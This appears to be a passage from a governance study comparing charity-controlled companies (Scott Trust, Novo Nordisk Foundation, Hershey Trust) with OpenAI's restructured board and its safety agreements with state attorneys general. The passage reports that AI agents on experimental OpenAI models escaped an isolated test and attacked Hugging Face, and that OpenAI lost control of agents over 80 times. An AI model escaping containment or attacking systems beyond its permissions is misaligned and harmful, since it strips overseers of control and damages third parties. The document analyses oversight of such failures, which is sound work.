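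Sunde told staff that the board had applied five principles. The trust had to remain a part-owner, and the Observer had to have secure long-term funding. The other owners had to take a long view and support editorial independence, and the buyer needed a mature board structure with a role for the trust. He believed that the deal met all five.

In its annual report, the Scott Trust said the Guardian and the Observer faced different challenges and needed different solutions. Viner had described the Observer as a one-day, print-only title sold only in the UK, while the Guardian was expanding abroad and online. Tortoise promised to keep the Observer in print and build its own website for it.

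The final terms gave the trust a 9% stake in Tortoise. Tortoise said it would invest £25 million over five years, of which the trust contributed £5 million, according to Press Gazette. The trust also took a seat on Tortoise's main board and another on its editorial board. It can use these seats to object, but it can't stop a decision that the other owners support.

The staff had reasonable objections. About 70 Observer journalists were due to move to Tortoise, which was losing money and planned to charge for online articles. Many of the journalists had wanted to write for a large audience that could read their work free. They also accused the trust of negotiating with only one bidder.

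GMG replied that it had looked for other investors at the start and received no credible alternative. Lawyers for two anonymous parties had contacted it but given no substantive details, and the businessman Dale Vince was interested only if the Tortoise deal fell through. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a publicly announced auction might have attracted bidders who didn't know in early 2024 that the Observer was for sale.

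The morning after the vote, staff jeered Sunde and Viner at a crowded meeting, as Ponsford (2024) reported in *Scott Trust and Guardian management face staff fury over Observer sale*. An award-winning journalist who had worked there for 34 years asked Sunde to name him. Sunde couldn't, and replied that he had spent much of his life promoting liberal journalism and cared about the Guardian.

A part-time chair can't know hundreds of journalists, and a board that knew them all well might find it harder to make an unpopular decision. But the directors had a journalist on their board and months to consult the staff, and the union still accused them of causing "a crisis in governance". They had either underestimated the staff's anger or decided to accept it.

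A second 48-hour strike didn't change the decision, and the sale took effect in April 2025. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, yielded to their employees within days in November 2023. But the Scott Trust was under less pressure, because nobody had offered to hire all the Guardian's journalists at once. The trust also had the managers' support. The chairs of both boards, the editor and the chief executive all signed the email announcing the decision.

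The Observer sale is a good test of whether the trust could withstand pressure from staff. It is little evidence of whether the trust could overrule managers, because the directors seem to have done what the managers also wanted.

The sale of the Observer fits the trust's core purpose, which covers only the Guardian. Guardian Media Group's revenue grew by 2% in the following year, even though the sale reduced print revenue by about £18 million, and its losses fell. But the growth came mainly from the US, so the sale can't explain much of it. Whether the trust served its secondary purpose of promoting liberal journalism depends on how the Observer does once Tortoise has spent the £25 million.

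### What economists found in Denmark

Denmark has many industrial foundations, which own controlling stakes in businesses. Founders often set them up to keep the company independent after their death and to give away some of the profits. Such foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

If the usual theory about ownerless nonprofits were the whole story, these foundations' companies should become wasteful.

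In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues tested whether such owners behave differently. They compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies on how long the owners kept their shares, how often the companies replaced their managers, how much they borrowed and how long they survived. They also built an index of long-term behavior in investment, financing and employment.

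The foundations kept their shares longer. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on the index and survived longer.

Survival is an ambiguous measure of success. A foundation can refuse to sell, so its company is less likely to disappear in a takeover, but a company sold at a high price hasn't necessarily failed. Founders may also be more willing to create a foundation when the company is already strong and profitable. If so, some of these companies would have lasted under any owner.

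The low turnover of managers is even harder to interpret. Dismissals are rare when a patient owner gives a good chief executive time to carry out a plan, but also when an inattentive owner leaves a bad one in place.

Profits are a more direct test of waste. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed companies. Because these companies are listed, having outside investors and a public share price may make them easier for the foundation to monitor. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a company needs a profit-seeking owner to be well run.

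In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having different people on the two boards. They suggested that a more distant foundation board can judge the company more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

This finding is a reason to worry about OpenAI's overlapping boards, but it is only a correlation. A foundation may find it easier to keep its distance when the company is doing well and step in when it isn't.

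### The Novo Nordisk Foundation changes a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It holds about 28% of the shares through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than those of ordinary investors. The OpenAI Foundation also has far more control than its share of the equity would give it.

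Novo Nordisk was briefly Europe's most valuable company. Then its American competitor Eli Lilly took much of the market for weight-loss drugs, and Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half from its mid-2024 peak. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a former chief executive of the company, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

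In October the board proposed adding some new skills while keeping most of its existing members, but the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. The chair, Helge Lund, and all six other independent directors announced that they would leave. At a stockholders' meeting on 14 November, the Foundation used its votes to install a new board with Sørensen as chair.

The Foundation handled the change much better than OpenAI's directors did theirs in 2023. It had a chair ready who had run the company for 16 years, and a new chief executive had been in place since August. The wait for the stockholders' meeting also gave everyone a few weeks to prepare. No rival was ready to hire the staff, and the Foundation could outvote any investor who objected.

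Novo Nordisk's problem was easy to see, because a director of the Foundation could follow the share price and Eli Lilly's sales in a newspaper. By the time the Foundation replaced the company's board, the company had been in trouble for more than a year. But if an AI developer skipped a safety test and nothing went wrong, its sales and share price would look the same or better.

The Foundation also stepped in to restore the company's commercial success, so its financial interest matched its duty as an owner. The case is good evidence that a foundation can dismiss a whole group of directors, but it provides little evidence about whether one would do so to make a profitable company more cautious.

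Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company, which reduces the distance between them that Hansmann and Thomsen linked to better performance. If the new strategy fails, the Foundation's other directors will have to judge a plan that their own chair has led. The investors who own most of the shares can object but can't replace him.

### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, who founded the American chocolate company, gave most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school for poor children. The trust still controls the company through shares with extra votes. The trust's board members choose their successors and also oversee the school, so the same people are responsible for the children, the investments and the control of a large business.

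By 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares. If the company had run into serious trouble, the school would have lost much of its income. The trustees therefore decided to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments, as most financial advisers would recommend to anyone with so much of their wealth in a single company.

Residents of Hershey, the Pennsylvania town that had grown up around the factory, feared that a buyer would close the plant. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, and the court temporarily did so. In September the trustees gave up on selling, although Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, had offered about $12.5 billion for the Hershey company.

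In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what this cost. After adjusting for general market movements, they found that the shares rose by more than 25% on the news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% after the trustees abandoned it. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust.

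These estimates measure what investors thought the shares were worth, and buyers normally pay extra for control. They leave out what the town would have lost if a new owner had moved the jobs elsewhere. But the trust existed to support the school, so the trustees had a strong case for putting the children first. By protecting the town, the attorney general may have left the children worse off.

The trust's purchase of a struggling golf course for about $12 million in 2006 led the attorney general's office to investigate the trustees' conduct. A 2013 settlement tightened the rules on conflicts of interest, property purchases and trustees' pay.

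Trustees typically received more than $100,000 a year for their work at the trust, and those who also sat on the chocolate company's board received a second fee. OpenAI's businesses paid its outside directors a similar amount in 2024. High fees did not keep the trust out of trouble, and trustees who chose their own successors could expect to receive those fees for a long time.

In 2016 a second agreement with the attorney general's office limited the trustees' pay, restricted them to ten years in office, and required several long-serving members to leave. The state had enough power to make the trustees accept these terms, but doing so took three years.

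### The three bodies compared

The Scott Trust, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey Trust all have more resources of their own than OpenAI's charity had in 2023.

| | Scott Trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people in control | The sitting directors, with a staff vote to guide one appointment | Mostly the sitting directors, though employees elect some members | The sitting trustees |
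| Are they paid, and by whom? | Yes, mostly £14,000 a year from the trust | Yes, by the Foundation, and by the company if they sit on its board too | Yes, by the trust, and by the company if they sit on its board too |
| Own staff | A company secretary and an investment team | Large grant-making and investment teams | An investment team and the school's staff |
| Own money | £1.35 billion in investments | Dividends from the company and a large portfolio of other investments | Dividends from the company and other investments |
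| Main powers | Appoints the editor and GMG's chair, and approves budgets and major sales | Elects the company's directors with about 77% of the votes | Elects most of the company's directors with a majority of the votes |
| Who can enforce the purpose | Mainly its own directors, since no charity regulator oversees it | The Danish Business Authority, which supervises such foundations | Pennsylvania's attorney general and a state court |

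The Scott Trust has the weakest outside enforcement and arguably the best record of protecting its purpose. Its board includes the editor and a journalist, who would notice early if the trust began to neglect the newspaper. Neither they nor the readers have legal power to enforce the purpose, but readers supply nearly two-thirds of the Guardian's revenue and could stop paying if the trust ignored it.

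### Newspapers, drugs and chocolate

All three businesses are old, and their owners understand them fairly well. A trustee can read the Guardian every morning. Chocolate has changed little in a century, and people buy it in good years and bad. Novo Nordisk's science is far harder, but government regulators decide whether its drugs are safe enough to sell, so the Foundation's directors don't have to.

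The directors of an AI developer often do have to make that decision. They may be deciding about a kind of system that didn't exist two years earlier, using tests whose reliability the testers dispute. A director who learned about AI in 2023 would have had to relearn much of it by 2026, while a board that has spent a decade learning the newspaper business still knows most of what it needs.

Steady income also gives an owner time to decide. The Scott Trust took most of a year to decide on Tortoise's offer, and the Guardian could have carried on without a sale. The trust can cover a £17 million loss without asking investors for help. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, had enough leverage in 2024 to make their money conditional on a restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than the Scott Trust, but most of its wealth is its stake in the company, so it would have to sell or borrow against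 those shares before it could support OpenAI through a long delay.

The Danish results have the same limit. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less and kept their managers longer, which suits a brewer with loyal customers. An AI developer that raised money as cautiously might fall behind its competitors within a year. Its controlling charity would then have to decide whether that was acceptable, a choice Carlsberg's owners have rarely faced.

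## Can attorneys general make up for weak boards?

Attorneys general can stop a charity's board from giving up something important and can sue after something goes badly wrong. They can do much less in between, when a board does most of its work. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped keep OpenAI under its charity's control and won unusual terms on safety. Nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, and California could only investigate and sue afterwards.

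### Who can take a charity's directors to court?

To sue, a person needs standing, which usually means a personal stake in the dispute. Stockholders have a stake because they lose money when their company wastes it. Donors no longer own the money they have given to a charity, so courts generally treat any later misuse as a wrong to the public rather than to the donor. Beneficiaries can rarely sue either, because they tend to be a large and shifting group with no individual claim to the money.

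OpenAI is an extreme case, since its charity exists to benefit everyone. If every beneficiary had standing, any of eight billion people could challenge any decision the directors made. States avoid this by giving one official, the attorney general, the power to enforce the public's claim. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity'", though only Delaware voters elect her.

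Directors can sue too, but they seldom do. A director who suspects wrongdoing has to find money for lawyers, collect evidence against colleagues and keep meeting with them during the case. Resigning is much easier, but a director who resigns before suing may lose the right to sue. When Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board in 2023, they took their complaints to investigators and later to a magazine.

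A private person can also ask an attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a "relator". Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former OpenAI directors, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for this permission, and he refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). His refusal was reasonable if he didn't want the owner of a competing AI company to speak for the public. But if a state keeps control of these cases, it has to bring the worthwhile ones itself.

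### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued OpenAI on his own account in 2024. He had given it about $38 million in its early years and argued that the money came with a charitable purpose, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman betrayed by turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business. The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (meaning the two men had profited unfairly), and Microsoft's alleged help with the breach. Musk asked the court to remove both men from OpenAI's leadership and unwind its restructuring. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the damages he sought at $150 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put them at about $130 billion and reported that the money would have gone to OpenAI's charity.

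On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Under California law, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about plans for a for-profit arm since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself.

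The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

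Time limits like these are a serious obstacle to private lawsuits over mission drift. The first worrying decision gives a donor little evidence for a lawsuit, and the deadline may pass before a clear pattern emerges.

The case was still useful because it produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's board that no tax return or official summary contained. Musk could afford to take it to trial, but few donors to any charity could, and he was also a competitor trying to break up a rival. OpenAI used the same litigation to subpoena several of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, for their internal communications and any ties to Musk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that advocates saw this as intimidation. A small charity may decide not to voice its objections if it expects its emails to end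 up in court.

### What can an attorney general do?

An attorney general usually starts by asking questions and can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. If the answers are worrying, the office can negotiate changes, as Pennsylvania's did when it made long-serving Hershey trustees step down. It can also ask a court to block a deal, make directors repay money, remove them from the board or, in the worst cases, dissolve the charity.

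Removing directors from a weak board requires proof of serious misconduct, and trusting a chief executive too much probably isn't enough. If the remaining directors then choose the replacements, the new board may be much like the old one.

OpenAI answers to two of these offices, because its charity is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

Most states have few people overseeing charities. A 2016 study by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff doing this work in state offices nationwide, including accountants, investigators and clerks as well as lawyers. Of the jurisdictions that responded, 31% had less than one full-time person for the job, and only 19% had ten or more. The United States has more than a million charities, or roughly 3,000 for each full-time staff member. These figures are ten years old, and staffing at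 individual offices may have changed since.

An office with one lawyer has to choose its cases carefully, and legal scholars generally think these offices concentrate on fraud and do not pursue poor oversight. Fraud is easier to prove because it leaves bank records and angry victims, while a director accused of inattention can usually point to meetings attended and advice taken.

New York's case over the St. Clare's Hospital pensions is a partial exception because it was about inattentive directors, but the state brought it only after people had lost their pensions. Directors of an AI developer could ignore safety reports for years without losing money or harming anyone, so an attorney general would have no reason to investigate.

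### How two offices changed OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's restructuring was different because the company announced it in advance and wanted to know that neither state would fight it. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, two months before OpenAI published the plan that would have ended the charity's control. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations".

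Critics pressed the attorneys general to go further. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofits petitioning him had "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. By 15 May, the date of that letter, OpenAI had already agreed to keep the charity in control.

Delaware's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also cited its talks with them when it changed course, which supports that account, although Delaware's office had reason to claim some credit after a year on the case. The nonprofits' campaign and Musk's lawsuit were also putting pressure on the company, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

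The revised plan still needed months of work. Delaware hired its own outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Jennings wanted safety to come before profit, and wanted the charity to keep control and get a fair share of the money and access to OpenAI's technology.

The attorneys general had unusual leverage because investors could have demanded billions of dollars back if OpenAI didn't restructure, so a long court fight with either state would have been very expensive. Most of that leverage disappeared once the deal closed.

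### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object to the restructuring. The two states' terms are mostly the same. The table uses the paragraph numbers in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | Paragraphs | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2, 7 | The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors. |
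| Mission | 3–6 | Both organizations have the same mission, and the Foundation's directors must act in support of it. |
| Safety decisions | 8 | On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | 9–11 | The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It has "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but can't be a director there. |
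| Resources for the Foundation | 13 | OpenAI Group provides the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. |
| Nonprofit-only directors | 14 | Within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair will serve only on the Foundation's board. |
| Independent directors | 15, 16 | Independent directors make up a majority of OpenAI Group's board and fill its audit, pay and nominations committees. |
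| Annual report | 17 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. |
| Meetings with the state | 18 | Members of a Foundation board committee are available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. |
| Notice | 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or moving either headquarters out of California. |
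| Outside experts | 20 | The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. |
| Training | 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties to each. |

These terms are substantial. The law on public benefit corporations lets directors balance the mission against stockholders' returns, but paragraph 8 bars them from considering returns whenever safety is at stake. Paragraph 11 also matters because risk limits are written in advance, and a new model can be dangerous in a way nobody thought to measure.

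Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Bonta decided not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate, so he can reconsider if it was false.

Some critics wanted the charity to be much more separate from the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She contrasted OpenAI with California's health insurers, whose conversions in the 1990s created foundations with independent boards, though those foundations weren't meant to oversee the insurers. The attorneys general could have insisted on completely separate boards and still left the charity in control. That would have answered Bell's objection better than two nonprofit-only seats do.

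### Where the terms run out

Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI Group $5 billion. Paragraph 8 bars its directors from counting that as a loss to stockholders. But a director who sincerely believes OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals could count the same $5 billion as a loss to the mission. OpenAI has defended its growth in roughly this way for years. An attorney general who suspected that the directors were really thinking about the share price would struggle to prove it.

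The agreement doesn't define "safety and security" either. If managers treat a decision as an ordinary product matter, the mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right may never apply. A separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group sets out the approval right. OpenAI had to give that contract to Bonta but hasn't published it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so outsiders can't tell what the committee is entitled to see.

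The notice rule covers changes to who controls OpenAI and what it is for, but not decisions to release a model or restart a dangerous test. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the SSC's powers, but not about how the committee uses them.

Paragraph 20 lets Bonta hire bankers to value a merger at the Foundation's expense, but it doesn't cover hiring an engineer to check whether a test environment is secure. He could still pay for one from his own budget. Even for the listed transactions, California gets notice and information but no veto, so Bonta would have to go to court to stop one.

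Several other terms depend on the directors using them. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what resources it needs, so it could demand ten safety investigators. But most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would pay for them, and the agreement doesn't set a minimum level of resources. The company's own chief compliance officer helps train directors on putting the mission first.

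Only the attorney general and the charity are parties to the California agreement. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general's office, but almost certainly can't enforce it.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test and reached the internet. Over roughly two and a half days, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

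The weeks before the attack show how little quarterly meetings with a regulator can do. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed within a week. The agreement didn't require OpenAI to call Bonta at any of these points. If OpenAI had called him, his lawyers would have needed to understand the test well enough to disagree with the engineers running it.

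Bonta responded fairly quickly once the attack was public. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. By early September he had opened a formal investigation. At the end of that month his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He also joined other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers.

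On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His office, the California Department of Justice, argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised the tests, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.

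OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, which supports his point. But Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of them in scope and impact. Other developers' failures are also a weak defense for a company whose directors accepted special duties on safety.

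The investigation has already led OpenAI to tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor. But a part-time director who had heard about even ten of them in the spring would have had good reason to ask for a halt.

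The lawsuit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance (endangering a community or a large number of people). California could bring these claims against an AI company that isn't controlled by a charity. They are also easier to prove than a breach of paragraph 8. Bonta can compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with what it did, without having to show what a director was thinking.

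Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position, because he is also responsible for protecting its assets. He wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to at most $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI Group takes in about every three minutes. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger number. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from its risky practices and change how it works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change OpenAI's testing would matter far more than the penalties.

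Jennings promised in 2025 to hold OpenAI accountable, "including and especially" on safety, but it isn't clear whether she has taken any formal step over the attack. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition demanding answers from the company about the attack. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has caused to children and adults. Sharing the work partly makes up for small offices, but it also means that OpenAI's lawyers spend their time on harms that have already made the news.

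### Can they be relied on?

The best argument for relying on attorneys general is that they changed the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI's board had endorsed a plan that would have ended the charity's control. If neither state had objected, the Foundation might have no Safety and Security Committee, and there might be no rule that puts the mission ahead of stockholders' interests in safety decisions. Two offices with outside help were enough, and a national inspectorate might have taken years to create.

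But attorneys general also have interests that have nothing to do with benefiting humanity. Much of the California agreement's preamble is about jobs, economic growth and tax revenue, and its first paragraph commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might therefore hesitate to slow the industry down. Bonta sued anyway, which is good evidence that the money hasn't made him lenient toward OpenAI so far, though a successor could be.

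Staffing limits California less than it limits most states. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, more than many states have for all their charities. California still took four months after the attack to sue. That is fast for a case this complicated, but it was far too late to contain the agents. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the suit. If California wins, a judge may order OpenAI to run its tests more safely. The Safety and Security Committee could have required that in June without proving anything in court.

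## Can OpenAI's present board oversee the company?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack only if it knew something was wrong with them. OpenAI's present board is better equipped than the six directors of November 2023. It has eleven members, including two specialists in AI safety, and the SSC has already used its power to delay releases. But nine of the eleven also govern the company they are supposed to oversee, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to find out what managers don't tell them.

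### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run banks, joined in July. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September.

| Director | Background | Joined | Vote at OpenAI Group? | Known role on the SSC |
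|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI startup Sierra; former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Yes | None |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned March 2024 | Yes | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | 2018 | Yes | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor; former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Yes | None |
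| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | 2024 | No, observer only | Chair |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | January 2025 | Yes | None |
| David Vélez | Bank executive | July 2026 | Yes | None |
| Robin Vince | Bank executive | July 2026 | Yes | None |
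| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | September 2026 | No, observer only | Member |

Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman is now the only executive on the board, whereas executives held half the seats just before his dismissal. The new directors have the experience that Ilya Sutskever thought the old board lacked. Several have run large organizations, and Seligman handled a major hacking crisis at Sony.

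Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also vote on OpenAI Group's board, though, so overruling OpenAI Group's board would require them to go against a board they belong to. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, could object but could be outvoted nine to two. The overlap is less of a problem for safety decisions, because the SSC can use its approval right without persuading the whole board. But two of the SSC's four known members, D'Angelo and Nakasone, also vote on OpenAI Group's board.

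### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreement with California required a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

Christiano led research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop a standard method of training language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

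He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates advanced AI models. In that job, he will recuse himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals restrict his government work, so they don't stop him from voting on anything at the Foundation. The government does lose his help with model evaluations, which he had worked on at the center.

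Christiano is unusually blunt about AI risk for someone who oversees an AI company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. Outsiders can't easily apply that standard to his own committee, because it does almost all its work in private.

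*OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, called the appointment a last-minute "bare minimum" and suggested it was a public relations move. Six weeks early is hardly last-minute, and OpenAI's motive matters less than what Christiano does with the seat. The report's point about numbers is stronger, since two nonprofit-only directors out of eleven can't win a vote without support from other directors.

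### Customers, suppliers and directors

Critics also say several directors have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It also puts Altman's stake in the fusion company Helion at about $1.7 billion and reports that OpenAI has been discussing buying power from Helion. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI business partner. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that tracked the restructuring, adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

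Some of the interests could affect safety decisions much more than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT has little to gain from a reckless release. A shareholder in a chip supplier, such as D'Angelo, gains when OpenAI buys more computing power. A long pause in training could discourage those purchases, and D'Angelo sits on the committee that could require a pause. His stake could be too small to influence him, but the critics don't give its size.

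OpenAI can reply that outside business interests don't automatically make a director dependent on management. Its agreement with California lets the board decide whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who works for the company, and Inside Philanthropy reports that he holds no equity in it. It also reports that Taylor defends the structure as keeping "mission-focused governance" at the center. According to Shivon Zilis, Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and didn't vote on that deal.

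Disclosure and abstention are sensible for a single contract but work less well for decisions about the pace of the whole company, because a director can't abstain from every decision that affects how many chips OpenAI buys. OpenAI hadn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in early September 2026.

A US House committee has opened an investigation into Altman's interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine them before OpenAI lists its shares. Neither step is a finding of wrongdoing.

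### How the Safety and Security Committee works

Before OpenAI releases a model, the SSC reviews it and can ask managers for more information or halt the release. By then, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff, should have judged how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee therefore works mostly from evidence that the company's own employees have gathered and interpreted.

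Kolter testified about the committee's record in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. He said it had twice "formally requested a delay", and that its questions and requests for more data had often delayed other models too. He said managers hadn't pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is the best evidence that the board can slow the company. A formal request suggests managers would otherwise have gone ahead, so the committee probably changed at least two decisions. The delays caused by questions may be just as valuable, because managers who expect hard questions have a reason to run better tests.

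But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and Not For Private Gain, which quoted his testimony, noted the lack of detail about when and why the committee used its powers. A two-day delay to finish a report would mean much less than a two-month delay that gave a competitor the lead. Managers may have put up no resistance because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that barely affected them.

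A review just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing. The committee's formal remit covers the development and deployment of models, so it could intervene much earlier. Whether it does probably depends on the company's rules about what staff must report.

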